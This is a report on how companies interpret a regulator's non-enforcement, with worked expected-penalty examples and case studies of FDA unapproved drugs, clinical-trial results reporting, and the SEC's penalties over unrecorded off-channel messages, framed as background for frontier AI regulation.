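# Rules Left Unenforced: How Companies Read a Regulator's Silence, and What It Means for Frontier AI Law

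## What it means when a regulator does not enforce

Non-enforcement means that a regulator, or any other body in charge of a rule, does not penalize people who break it. Jaywalking in New York City was an example. It had been illegal since 1958 and nearly every New Yorker did it, according to CBS News's *Jaywalking officially legalized in New York City*. The fine could reach $250, but in a city of more than eight million people, the police wrote just 867 summonses in 2024, by the count in the New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior*. The city ended the ban in 2025.

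Drug makers, banks, advertisers and employers are all subject to some rules that regulators seldom enforce. Each company has to judge whether the lack of enforcement means that the regulator has given up on the rule or that a case is coming. Developers of the most capable AI models now have to make the same judgment about rules so new that there is little record of enforcement to go on.

### Tolerance, legality and exemption

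A rule binds the people it covers, and a regulator can penalize them for breaking it. Guidance is a regulator's published view of what the law requires, and it usually isn't binding by itself. In the United States, an agency must give public notice and take comments before it makes a binding regulation, but it can issue guidance without doing either. Agencies therefore produce much more guidance than regulation, with estimates for individual agencies ranging from twenty to two hundred times as many pages. The legal scholar Parrillo (2019) interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* and found that companies often feel overwhelming pressure to follow guidance even when it isn't binding. A regulator's silence is harder to interpret when a company departs from guidance than when it breaks a rule, because the company may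 have found another lawful way to comply, leaving the regulator nothing to enforce.

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's freedom to choose which breaches to pursue. Announced forbearance is a public statement that the regulator will not enforce a rule against certain conduct, or not before a certain date. A no-action letter is narrower. In it, the regulator or its staff tells a company that it does not intend to act, or will not recommend action, against conduct the company has described. Price (2017) points out in *Reliance on Nonenforcement* that such assurances are often formally non-binding. They tell people what the government plans to do without changing the law. In silent non-enforcement, the regulator takes no action and does not say why, whether this will continue, or for how long.

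Even if the regulator does nothing, individuals, competitors or groups can often sue over a breach, which is called private enforcement. In New York, for example, a jaywalker who causes an accident can still face a civil suit, according to the West Side Spirit's *Jaywalking to Be Fully Decriminalized in NYC* (2025).

In this report, tolerated noncompliance means a breach that the regulator knows of, or could easily find, and leaves alone for a long time. It is easily confused with three other things, the first of which is legality. A tolerated breach is still illegal, so officials can choose whom to punish for it. Jaywalking became legal in New York City only when Local Law No. 98 of 2024 took effect, 120 days after it became law, and until then any officer could write a ticket. Officers wrote few, but Black and Hispanic people received 93% of the 2024 summonses, and the council found no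 evidence that they did 93% of the jaywalking.

Nor is a tolerated breach the same as an undetected one. A factory that falsifies its emissions reports may go for years without a penalty, but its clean record tells nobody what the environmental regulator would put up with, because the regulator never had the facts. (In American air pollution law, Parrillo notes, a source that reports its own violation usually gets a minor penalty, while deliberate falsification is much more likely to end in prosecution.)

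Finally, a formal exemption removes the duty itself. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2018) surveyed nine American agencies and separated three powers: waivers, which Congress has expressly authorized the agency to grant; exemptions, which an agency grants without such specific authorization; and discretion over violations that have already happened. Exemptions are common. The Federal Aviation Administration receives 400 to 500 requests a year outside its drone program and grants about three quarters of them. An airline with an exemption breaks no rule, whereas a company gains no legal protection when a regulator tolerates its violation, however long that lasts.

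Onlookers easily mistake lawful conduct for a violation that the regulator tolerates. Huang (2013), in *Shallow Signals*, describes a picnic in Central Park where a group on the lawn drinks wine as police officers walk past. A newcomer opens a bottle and gets a citation. The first group was sitting within the bounds of a café, where drinking was lawful. (Huang knows the incident firsthand, and a court later dismissed the citation.) Lawful behavior can spread misconduct when others copy it without knowing why it is lawful. A company that sees a competitor do something apparently forbidden is in the newcomer's position, because the competitor may have a license or a private settlement that outsiders haven't seen.

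### Why regulators leave breaches alone

The best-known list of reasons a regulator might not enforce a rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, to act against the drugs that states used for lethal injection, and the agency refused. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal, because an agency must weigh several factors: whether anyone has broken the law, whether its resources are better spent on another violation, whether it would win, whether the action fits its wider policy, and whether it has the means to act.

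Too few staff and other priorities, both on that list, are two of the most common causes of inaction, and they overlap. Catching more offenders takes more officers and cameras, and Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, observes that the money may do more good elsewhere, so even a well-run regulator leaves some breaches alone. The council member behind New York's jaywalking bill likewise told Michigan Public (2024) that police officers would rather spend their time on real safety concerns.

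Doubt about legal authority is a third cause of non-enforcement, and it was present in the execution case. The FDA rejected the prisoners' reading of the law, and the Court called the agency's jurisdiction a thorny question and declined to answer it. But the FDA also said that even if the prisoners were right, it would act in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud. Although the agency explained itself in writing, an outsider still could not tell whether it would have acted had its authority been clear.

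Officials may also disagree with the rule. A government that inherits strict immigration laws and wants more immigration can cut the enforcement budget or tell its officers to hold back, which Gilbert notes may be easier than changing the law. He also suggests that a legislature that wants drivers to do 55 miles an hour may post a limit of 45 because it expects them to exceed it. When the police then ignore drivers at 55, their inaction is a sign that the rule is working as the legislature hoped.

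One of the remaining two causes is that the agency is waiting for a stronger case. An agency that doubts it would win has reason to hold back, since a defeat in court could weaken the rule against everybody. The other cause is political instruction. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (2018) describes how an American president can deregulate without changing any statute, by appointing agency heads who direct their enforcement staff to do less.

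From outside, all six look the same, because no case appears and no document explains why. When Nielson surveyed agencies, they told him a good deal about waivers and exemptions, many of which they publish, but they "were not forthcoming" about discretion over past violations. Four of the nine left that part of the survey unanswered. The bureau that regulates alcohol and tobacco answered "no" when he asked whether it ever chooses not to enforce against known violations. He guesses that agencies keep quiet in the hope of encouraging compliance, which is reasonable enough, since publishing a list of the violations a regulator ignores would encourage more of them. In the 1970s John Lennon, who was fighting deportation, had to sue to make the federal government reveal its criteria for not deporting some immigrants.

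How long a regulator stays silent depends on why it is silent. A staff shortage lasts until the next budget. Doubt about the regulator's authority can end when a court rules, and a political instruction can end with an election. A regulator that is waiting for a better case may be getting closer to acting the longer it stays quiet. Because a company cannot see the cause, it cannot safely assume that the silence will continue.

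### The price of a breach

Economists have a standard way to describe what a penalty is worth to someone who may never pay it. It goes back to an essay of 1968 by Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. People offend, on this account, when they expect to do better by offending than by spending their time and money on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offense, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction, and U the value a person puts on an amount of money. The expected value of the offense is then

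p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a firm that cares only about money and is neutral toward risk, the expression simplifies to Y − pf, where p is the probability of a penalty and f is its size. The firm gains from a breach by avoiding the cost of compliance, so it complies when that cost is below pf and breaks the rule when it is above.

If a firm dislikes risk, raising the penalty by a given percentage deters it more than raising the probability of punishment by the same percentage. The reverse is true for a firm that enjoys risk. Becker's larger question was how much enforcement a society should pay for. Because catching offenders costs money, the best policy lets some of them go, so we should expect some silence even from a regulator that is doing its job well.

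Some companies do reason like this. An executive at a drug manufacturer told Parrillo that her company weighs the benefit of departing from FDA guidance against the probability of enforcement "times" the damage to the business. Across his interviews, he found that firms consider four things: the chance that the agency detects the conduct and opens a case (d), the cost of the case whatever its outcome (k), the chance that it ends in a finding of violation (v), and the sanction that follows (s). The expected cost of a breach is then d × (k + v × s). It is easy to forget k, but a company that wins may still have paid its lawyers and tied up its best engineers for a year.

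### What twelve quiet months do to a belief

The formula treats p as known, but in practice a firm has to estimate it, mostly from the regulator's past behavior. An invented example shows exactly how this reasoning works.

Suppose a firm thinks there is an 80% chance that its regulator is active and a 20% chance that it is dormant. An active regulator has a 10% chance of taking public action against someone in any given month, and a dormant one never does. Out of 1,000 such regulators, 800 would be active and 200 dormant. After twelve months, about 226 of the active ones (800 × 0.9¹²) would have taken no public action, along with all 200 dormant ones. For a firm that has seen twelve quiet months, the chance that its regulator is active is therefore 226 out of 426, or about 53%. After 24 quiet months, only about 64 active regulators would still be silent, along with the 200 dormant ones, and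 the chance would fall to 24%.

Compliance costs the firm $200,000 a year, and the penalty is $1 million. An active regulator would have a 30% chance of catching the firm in a given year. At the start, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.3 × $1 million, or $240,000, so complying is cheaper.

| Quiet months so far | Belief that the regulator is active | Expected penalty over the next year |
|---|---|---|
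| 0 | 80% | $240,000 |
| 6 | 68% | $204,000 |
| 7 | 66% | $197,000 |
| 12 | 53% | $159,000 |
| 24 | 24% | $73,000 |

By the end of the seventh month, complying costs more than the expected penalty for not complying, and after a full year the difference is about $41,000. Neither the law nor the penalty itself has changed in that time, and the regulator may have been active all along. Because a dormant regulator never acts, a single public action against any company would prove that this one is active and immediately raise the expected penalty to $300,000.

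How fast the belief falls depends on how often an active regulator would have shown itself. If the 10% were 2%, as might suit a regulator with few companies to watch and slow investigations, the firm would still be 76% sure after twelve quiet months that the regulator is active. The expected penalty would then be about $228,000, and complying would still be cheaper. A firm that expects a slow regulator to act as often as a busy one will decide too early that it is inactive. The wording of the law also affects what firms can infer from non-enforcement. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that a state that does not enforce a precise rule reveals fairly clearly that it lacks the capacity to do so. When it does not enforce a vague standard, the signal is noisier because onlookers cannot be sure that anyone broke the standard, and this uncertainty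 may keep firms compliant even though the state could not have acted.

Suppose instead that the regulator announces in January that it will bring no cases until the following January, and it keeps its word. An active regulator and a dormant one would both be silent that year, so the silence rules out none of the thousand imaginary regulators. Since 800 of them are active, the firm's belief that its regulator is active stays at 80%. It expects a penalty of $240,000 for the next year, and it complies.

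Announcing a delay avoids weakening the firm's belief that the regulator is active only if dormant regulators are no more likely than active ones to make such an announcement. If dormant regulators were twice as likely to make one, the announcement alone would lower that belief from 80% to 67%, at which point the expected penalty is $200,000 and the firm is indifferent between complying and not complying. A firm that expects no penalty for breaches during the announced year also has no financial reason to comply that year. The announcement protects compliance in the year after, but from the stated date on, each month without enforcement again lowers the firm's belief that the regulator is active.

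### What the arithmetic leaves out

Of the factors the example leaves out, reputation is the easiest to add. Parrillo's review of share-price studies reports that when a company has harmed outsiders, as polluters usually do, its market value falls by about as much as the fines and damages it will eventually pay. The fall is often much larger when the company has harmed its own customers or investors, and in accounting fraud cases it is about seven times the fines and damages. If lost trust doubles the damage to the invented firm, to $2 million, compliance is still worthwhile after 12 months without enforcement, but not after 24. Reputational loss mostly follows an enforcement action or news of one, so the loss a firm expects shrinks as it comes to doubt that the regulator will ever act.

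Conscience does not shrink in that way. Becker included it in a catch-all variable that covers a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, but then set it aside. In large companies, people may comply less out of conscience than because it is their job. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company told Parrillo that the operations staff who handle guidance have a sense that "when the government tells you to do something, you do it". She could not remember anyone ever asking her whether they could ignore some of it. People like this do not reconsider every month whether to comply, so the model will overstate how quickly their firms drift out of compliance. Field studies of compliance would have to measure by how much.

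The risk of private lawsuits adds to the penalty a firm expects from the regulator. If the invented firm also faced a 5% yearly risk of a $1 million lawsuit from a competitor or customer, its total expected penalty after a quiet year would rise by $50,000, from $159,000 to $209,000, making compliance worthwhile again. But the threat of a suit has this effect only if the suit can start without the regulator acting first. Several of Parrillo's interviewees described suits that follow an FDA warning letter, and if the FDA sends no letter, nothing prompts those suits.

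The last omission is that regulators change. The example assumes that a dormant regulator stays dormant, but new leadership can make a real one active again. If the chance of that is 1% each month, the firm's belief that the regulator is active will never fall below 10%, however long the silence. The greater danger comes from violations the firm has already committed. As Price puts the principle, discretion lets officials ignore past violations but not excuse future ones, and ignoring a violation does not erase it. How far courts protect people who relied on official assurances is a separate question, but it mattered to businesses selling marijuana. In August 2013 the U.S. Justice Department told its prosecutors that they could generally leave such businesses alone in states that had legalized and closely regulated the trade, although selling the drug remained a federal crime. In January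 2018, under a new president, the department withdrew the guidance.

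## Drugs: unapproved medicines and missing trial results

For years the FDA rarely acted against two large groups of violations. The first was the sale of medicines it had never approved, for which it eventually published a list of the products it would pursue first. The second was the failure of companies and universities to publish the results of their clinical trials. The agency was silent about these failures for long stretches, and by July 2026, almost nineteen years after Congress authorized fines, it had fined nobody.

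### Medicines that never went through approval

A 1938 law first required companies to show the US government that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 Congress added proof of effectiveness. Both laws exempted some older products if their makers left them unchanged, and many companies decided for themselves that their own drugs, or their copies of other companies' drugs, qualified. The FDA thought that very few did, but it would have had to make that case product by product, and it mostly didn't. By 2006 it estimated that several thousand unapproved products might be on sale, accounting for less than 2% of prescriptions. Some unapproved products were dangerous. In 1984 investigators linked E-Ferol, a vitamin E injection, to the deaths of about 40 premature infants.

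In June 2006 the FDA published a compliance guide, *Marketed Unapproved Drugs*, which set out its enforcement priorities. The agency would start with products that might be unsafe, products with no evidence that they worked, and health frauds. It would also favor cases against products that competed with an approved version, products whose makers were breaking other rules, and products reformulated to avoid an earlier enforcement action. The FDA warned that it could act against any illegally marketed product at any time, generally without notifying the company first.

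The FDA's priority on acting against unapproved drugs with an approved competitor gave companies a new reason to seek approval. Once one company had approval, the FDA was more likely to remove the unapproved versions from the market, often after a grace period of about a year. The agency acknowledged that the first company approved might then have the market to itself for a while. So a maker of an old, apparently harmless pill had to watch its competitors at least as closely as it watched the FDA. Some companies applied for approval, while others kept selling until the FDA named their drug.

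Colchicine, an old gout remedy, is the best-known example. The FDA had tolerated its sale without approval for decades, and the right dose remained unsettled. URL Pharma won approval for its version, Colcrys, in July 2009. In its main gout trial, which compared two doses with a placebo in 184 patients, the low dose worked about as well as the high one, with far less diarrhea. The FDA's review also drew attention to deaths among patients who took colchicine with certain other drugs, including a common antibiotic.

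The price of a colchicine pill then rose from 9 cents to $4.85, as Kesselheim and Solomon (2010) reported in *Incentives for Drug Development*. They estimated that Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, would go from spending about $1 million a year on colchicine to about $50 million. In September 2010 the FDA gave the remaining makers of unapproved colchicine tablets 45 days to stop production and 90 days to stop shipping. Those companies kept what they had already earned from the tablets. URL Pharma had the market to itself, and in 2012 the Japanese drug maker Takeda bought the company for $800 million.

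Colchicine's price rise was unusually large. Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *The FDA Unapproved Drugs Initiative*, followed 34 drugs for two years before and two years after the FDA acted or a company won approval. Among the 26 with price data, the median increase was 37%. The number of drugs in shortage rose from 17 to 25. The study had no comparison group, and American hospitals were short of many approved drugs in the same years, so the policy may not have caused all the shortages. Nearly 90% of the drugs that gained an approved version did so using existing literature or equivalence tests, without new clinical trials, so patients often paid more even though little new was learned about the drug.

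In November 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, ended the program and withdrew the guide, citing higher prices and shortages, but the drugs remained illegal. In May 2021, under a new president, the department and the FDA revoked that decision, saying it contained legal and factual errors. Any company that had read the November notice as permission to launch an unapproved product could therefore rely on that reading for only about six months. The FDA said it would write new guidance and set priorities according to risk in the meantime.

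### A duty to publish, and a long road to a fine

A company that tests a medicine has little commercial reason to publish a failure. *The TrialsTracker*, a 2016 paper about automated monitoring of unpublished trials, cites an earlier review which found that studies with negative or inconclusive results were twice as likely to stay unpublished. Doctors who see only the successes will overrate the drug. Congress responded in 2007 with section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires a trial's sponsor, or an investigator the sponsor designates, to submit summary results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The results are generally due within a year after researchers finish collecting data on the trial's main outcome.

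The duty covers trials that have some connection to the United States and test treatments the FDA regulates. It excludes phase 1 trials (the first small safety tests in people) and early feasibility studies of medical devices. By the FDA's count, more than 85% of registered trials fall outside the duty. Sponsors can also get extra time, such as while they seek approval for the product. An outsider who finds a trial with no results therefore can't tell at once whether anyone has broken the law. The FDA says its own staff must check confidential files to be sure.

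Enforcement starts with a preliminary notice, or pre-notice. On March 17, 2026, the FDA signed one addressed to Duchesnay, a Canadian company that had tested a nausea drug on pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results into the system as recently as June 2022 but never finished submitting them. The letter asked for the results and a written response within 30 days, after which the FDA would review the trial again. If the FDA then determines that a sponsor has broken the law, it must send a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor has another 30 days to correct the violation before the heavier fines become possible. In October, about seven months after the pre-notice, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

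Published summaries disagree about the size of the fine. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, put it at up to $10,000 a day. The law firm summary Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* has $15,107 a day, and a survey of universities, *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, has $14,724 per study per day. The statute, which the FDA quotes in its letter to Duchesnay, provides for two fines:

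- up to $10,000 "for all violations adjudicated in a single proceeding"; and
- up to $10,000 more for each day that the violation continues, starting only if the sponsor has not corrected it within 30 days of the formal notice.

The government raises both amounts each year for inflation, which explains the larger figures. The summaries leave out the date on which the daily fine starts. A sponsor that is five years late but posts its results 29 days after the formal notice can owe at most the first fine, $10,000 before inflation. If it ignores the notice for a year after the 30 days run out, it could owe another $3.65 million. A sponsor that cares only about fines can therefore wait for the notice before posting.

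Few sponsors have received one. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of notices and penalties still listed eight formal notices and no fines.

| Step | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Messages about more than 3,000 trials | March 30, 2026 |
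| Pre-notice | 232 | 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | 8 | 2021 to April 2026 |
| Fine | 0 | 2007 to July 2026 |

A sponsor could roughly estimate its risk from these figures. The FDA sent 39 pre-notices in 2023, according to *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. With about 3,000 trials overdue, each has about a 1.3% chance of drawing a pre-notice in a year. About 3.4% of pre-notices have led to a formal notice, so a trial's yearly chance of a formal notice is about 1 in 2,200. Even if every formal notice ended in the maximum fine for a full year, the expected fine would be only about $1,600. For a sponsor that posts results within 30 days of the notice, it would be less than $5. These estimates are too low for repeat offenders, whom the FDA says it singles out, and may be low for other sponsors because some recent pre-notices could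 still lead to formal notices. But the staff time needed to prepare a trial's results would easily cost more than $5.

### Most sponsors report anyway

In the spring of 2026 the FDA found that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results in the database. About 70% had therefore submitted something, far more than would have if fines were the only reason to comply. The law firm note King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not disclose which years it examined, or how many of the studies concerned drugs and how many concerned devices.

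Independent studies show that reporting used to be much rarer. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that only 13% of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 had reported results within a year. The figure was 17% for trials funded by industry, 8% for those funded by the NIH, and 6% for the rest, many of them academic. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that 1,722 of 4,209 trials (41%) had met the deadline by September 2019 and that government-funded trials again did worse than industry's. Including late reports, DeVito and colleagues put the share with results at 64%.

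The rise from 64% to about 70% over the following six and a half years is modest, and the two groups of trials may not be comparable. The earlier rise is larger but hard to attribute to any one cause, because detailed regulations that clarified the duty took effect in January 2017 and campaigners began publishing lists of institutions with missing results. All this happened without a fine and during a long gap in the FDA's letters.

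Differences between sponsors help explain why people comply. Companies have a better record than public funders, even though they have the most money riding on a bad result. This suggests that concealment is not the main cause of missing results, although the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said when the agency announced its 2026 findings that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, mostly see missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion about whose job it is, and sponsors that no longer exist. Two lawyers at another firm told Al-Faruque that researchers often don't know about the duty or think first of publishing in a journal. Unlike a large drug company, a university investigator may have no department to catch such lapses and no next product that will need the FDA's approval.

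A company could still report most of its trials and withhold the few that matter, and averages by type of sponsor would not reveal it. Companies with successful drugs are often late, too. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that the average time to posting was longer than the one year allowed. Companies seem to do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study and they know it expects a particular document. *Study*, a July 2026 news report from RAPS, said that sponsors completed the required research for nearly nine in ten drugs approved on condition of further study, and that most of the results became public.

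### What a letter does

The best evidence on the FDA's letters comes from *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021), which used a public records request to obtain the 58 pre-notices the agency sent between 2013 and April 2021. All but one concerned missing results. Half of those recipients submitted within 22 days, according to *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021). FDAnews' *Study Says FDA Should Step Up Trial Reporting Enforcement* reported that 90% responded promptly with what the agency wanted.

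There was no comparison group, and the FDA chose the recipients, so other sponsors might respond less well. Still, many of these results were already long overdue, and it is unlikely that so many sponsors were about to post them in the same month the letter came. The speed also suggests that the work was small or largely done. In the terms of Parrillo's interviews, a pre-notice makes detection certain, because the sponsor now knows that an official has its file open. It may also simply remind someone of a forgotten task. The response times can't separate these two effects, though the difference may not matter much for the FDA's purposes.

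A few recipients did nothing. Acceleron Pharma finished a trial in June 2017, ignored a pre-notice in July 2020, and in April 2021 became the first sponsor to receive a formal notice. The FDA's table lists a response letter dated December 2021 and no fine.

A major weakness of the letters was that the FDA did not publish them until late 2023. The agency sent the first batch in 2013 and 2014, then few or none until 2020, which Ramachandran described to Craven as a "huge gap". A sponsor that had received no letter could not learn that others had, so the FDA looked inactive to nearly everyone it regulated, even when it was sending letters. Outsiders also could not work out how it chose its targets. In August 2020 it published guidance on how it would seek fines, but Ramachandran found that the first three formal notices did not seem to follow it.

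### The petition for fines

In February 2023 Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a nonprofit that campaigns for access to drugs and research data, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year until compliance improved, issue formal notices to sponsors who ignored them, and fine those who still refused. It also asked for new enforcement priorities and a public list of pre-notices.

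A year later the FDA (2024) granted the request for a public list, and it had already posted all its past pre-notices in December 2023. It also agreed to consider the proposed priorities if it ever revised its guidance, but it refused the other requests. The FDA explained that no software can reliably identify the trials the law covers, so each letter takes staff away from other work, such as reviewing inspections of clinical trials. A fine takes much longer, because the agency must assemble evidence and witnesses and prove the violation, the sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative judge, and two rounds of appeal may follow. The FDA defended its decision not to seek any fines by citing *Heckler v. Chaney*, the case about execution drugs that it had won in 1985.

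The reply also included evidence that sponsors were behaving well. In more than 430 inspections since 2017, the FDA had found few violations of the reporting rules, and all five sponsors that had received a formal notice by December 2023 had resolved the matter. The inspection results are hard to reconcile with the agency's later finding that 29.6% of studies had no results. Perhaps the sponsors it inspects are unusually careful, or they fix problems when they are inspected. Fewer than 5% of pre-notices had come from inspections and complaints together, so inspections are probably a poor guide to the sponsors who fail to report.

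The petitioners wanted the FDA to begin with approved products, especially those tested with NIH money, because patients are already taking them. The FDA instead puts unapproved products first, reasoning that doctors can already read about an approved drug's safety and effectiveness on its label and in the agency's published reviews. The FDA's choice is reasonable given how few letters it sends, because the database may hold the only public record of what happened to the volunteers in an abandoned drug's trials.

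The case against fines is weaker. The FDA weighed the cost of a proceeding against the compliance of one sponsor, who would usually give in to a letter anyway. It did not discuss how a fine would affect the thousands of others, who would all learn from one public penalty that the process can end in a fine. A long fight ending in a $10,000 fine would be a less useful example, so the agency would need to choose a sponsor that had ignored a formal notice for months. There may have been no such sponsor, if all those the FDA could still find had complied by then. In some pre-notice cases, the company had gone out of business and the FDA closed the file without getting any trial results.

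The NIH funds many of the overdue trials and can withhold grant money, which might be a stronger sanction. According to Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a 2022 government audit found that more than half of the NIH-funded trials it examined had broken the reporting rules. The NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible noncompliance to institutions that receive its grants, according to the survey of universities. That is more than all the FDA's pre-notices combined.

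### Reading the 2026 reminders

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not cleared the database's quality checks. Some of the trials had public funding. The agency described the messages as an extra chance to comply before it considered further action.

Lawyers quickly told their clients that enforcement was increasing. In its client guide *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), Foley & Lardner called the reminders "a clear shift toward more proactive, data-driven enforcement". Greenberg Traurig warned that the reminders could come up in private lawsuits, where a harmed patient might cite missing results as a sign that the company had hidden a risk.

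Law firms had reported signs of a turning point before. In January 2025, Morgan Lewis' *Clinicaltrials.gov* (2025) suggested that a single new notice, to an Italian foundation, might signal more enforcement. The next dated notice in the FDA's table came a year later. Firms that sell compliance advice have an interest in warning of enforcement, and a client that followed each warning would have overestimated its risk of a fine every time, though it would also have obeyed the law at small cost. Makary, the official who had spoken most sharply about hidden results, had left the FDA by June 2026, when Foley & Lardner published its guide.

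It is still unclear whether the reminders changed behavior. The earlier pre-notices give some reason for optimism, because they also began by asking for voluntary compliance. But a mass message is easier to ignore than a pre-notice, which named a trial that FDA staff had checked by hand and explicitly threatened a formal notice. To measure the reminders' effect, the FDA would have to count how many of the 3,000 trials posted results in the months afterward and compare them with similar trials whose sponsors received no message. The October letters to Duchesnay and Addex don't show whether the reminders worked, and Duchesnay's case had begun before the reminders went out.

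Before the reminders in March, a sponsor with missing results could suppose that nobody had noticed. More than 2,200 sponsors now know that the FDA has noticed, and if it does nothing further, they will have much better reason to conclude that it doesn't intend to act.

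## Finance: unrecorded messages and written promises of no action

The FDA has never fined anyone for missing trial results, so a sponsor that expected no fine has so far been right. For years, employees of American banks and brokers discussed business on personal phones without keeping the messages. Firms that expected no fine for this were wrong, because between December 2021 and January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. Unlike the banks, an online lender called Upstart had a written statement from 2017 to 2022 from a different regulator, saying that the regulator did not plan to act against Upstart's AI model.

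### Bankers' messages on personal phones

An SEC rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves, to keep their communications about their "business as such". Investigators use these records to find out who knew what. The rule is much older than the mobile phone. Two lawyers, Choe and Patrone (2026), write in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that for many years it in effect covered only the more formal messages that people would have put on paper. People then began texting much of what they used to say in a hallway, where nobody had to keep a record.

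Employees at JPMorgan's broker-dealer often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021). They did not hide this from colleagues, and managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the firm's policies, did it too. When SEC staff sent subpoenas in other investigations, the firm frequently did not search its employees' phones, and the staff never got some of the evidence. In December 2021 JPMorgan admitted all this, paid the SEC $125 million and agreed to hire a compliance consultant. A parallel settlement with the CFTC, which regulates derivatives markets, brought the total to $200 million (Shearman & Sterling, *SEC And CFTC Bring $200 Million Settled Action Against Financial Institution*).

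On the same day, the SEC announced that it was investigating other firms and invited any firm with similar problems to come forward. Choe and Patrone count about 100 actions over the next three years, at an average of roughly $20 million each. In the last group, in January 2025, twelve firms paid a total of $63 million, with penalties from $600,000 to $12 million. The SEC chose whom to investigate, so these figures do not show what share of firms broke the rule. But the practice was common enough for one defendant to argue in court that an "industry-wide issue" was no evidence of misconduct.

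It is debatable whether the SEC had tolerated the practice. It knew in general that traders used unofficial channels. Its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, cited a 2013 foreign exchange scandal in which they had done so. The SEC could have asked firms about personal phones years earlier. But firms that left phones out of their searches kept it from learning how many messages were missing. A firm whose own supervisors were texting clients could not tell whether the SEC accepted texting or did not know how common it was. The JPMorgan settlement removed that doubt for every firm at once, but by then it was too late to recover old messages, and JPMorgan paid in 2021 for messages from 2018.

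Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reported that the penalty campaign had increased firms' record-keeping efforts, and a compliance blog, RiskTemplate (2026), describes programs built around surveillance software and certifications. It is harder to establish how much less bankers now text. A written ban is weak evidence of change, because some firms had bans all along and their employees ignored them.

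### Whether the SEC made a new rule by fining people

Critics of the campaign say that the SEC should have proposed a new rule and taken public comments instead of expanding an old one through settlements. A settlement binds only the firm that signs it, and no judge has to decide whether the agency's reading of the rule is correct. In September 2024, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from an action against the investment bank Qatalyst, writing that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance". Qatalyst had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, has said of the campaign, "That's not how a regulator should have acted."

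The SEC answered in 2021 that the duty to keep records dated from the 1930s and that only the technology had changed. Gensler called the requirements "time-tested".

A federal judge in Illinois considered both positions in February 2026. Arete Wealth Management, a broker-dealer involved in a fraud case, had asked the judge to dismiss the record-keeping charge against it. It argued that "business as such" was too vague, that it had lacked fair notice of what the rule required, and that the SEC had relied on "headline-grabbing enforcement settlements" instead of clear guidance. The judge rejected all three arguments. The texts dealt with customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising, which the judge considered plainly the business of a broker-dealer. It did not help Arete that others did the same, because the judge did not accept that "misconduct is excused simply because it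 recurs". The dissenting commissioners' views did not help either, because they had themselves concluded that the rules needed modernizing, and the judge wrote that "the rules say what they say" until that happens.

The SEC has the stronger argument for messages like those at JPMorgan and Arete, which concerned deals and customers. Arete also had a policy against texting, and its brokers knew about it. The complaint is more persuasive for borderline messages, such as a text telling a client that the banker is running late. The Arete ruling, made at an early stage of the case, does little to settle those. AI is creating more borderline cases because meeting assistants now transcribe conversations that would once have gone unrecorded. The SEC's director of investment management has acknowledged that AI-generated records have made the confusion worse.

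The critics also have a point that the SEC could have warned the whole industry and set a deadline before it fined anyone. Some firms would have complied, and others might have taken the warning no more seriously than their employees took the ban on texting.

### The campaign stops and the rule stays

The SEC has brought no similar group of cases since January 2025. In March 2026 Uyeda told a conference of investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritize cases that involved only unrecorded messages, as Nicodemus (2026) reported for Compliance Week. In April, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the SEC announced that it had "put a stop to regulation by enforcement" and criticized its earlier reliance on novel legal theories in such cases.

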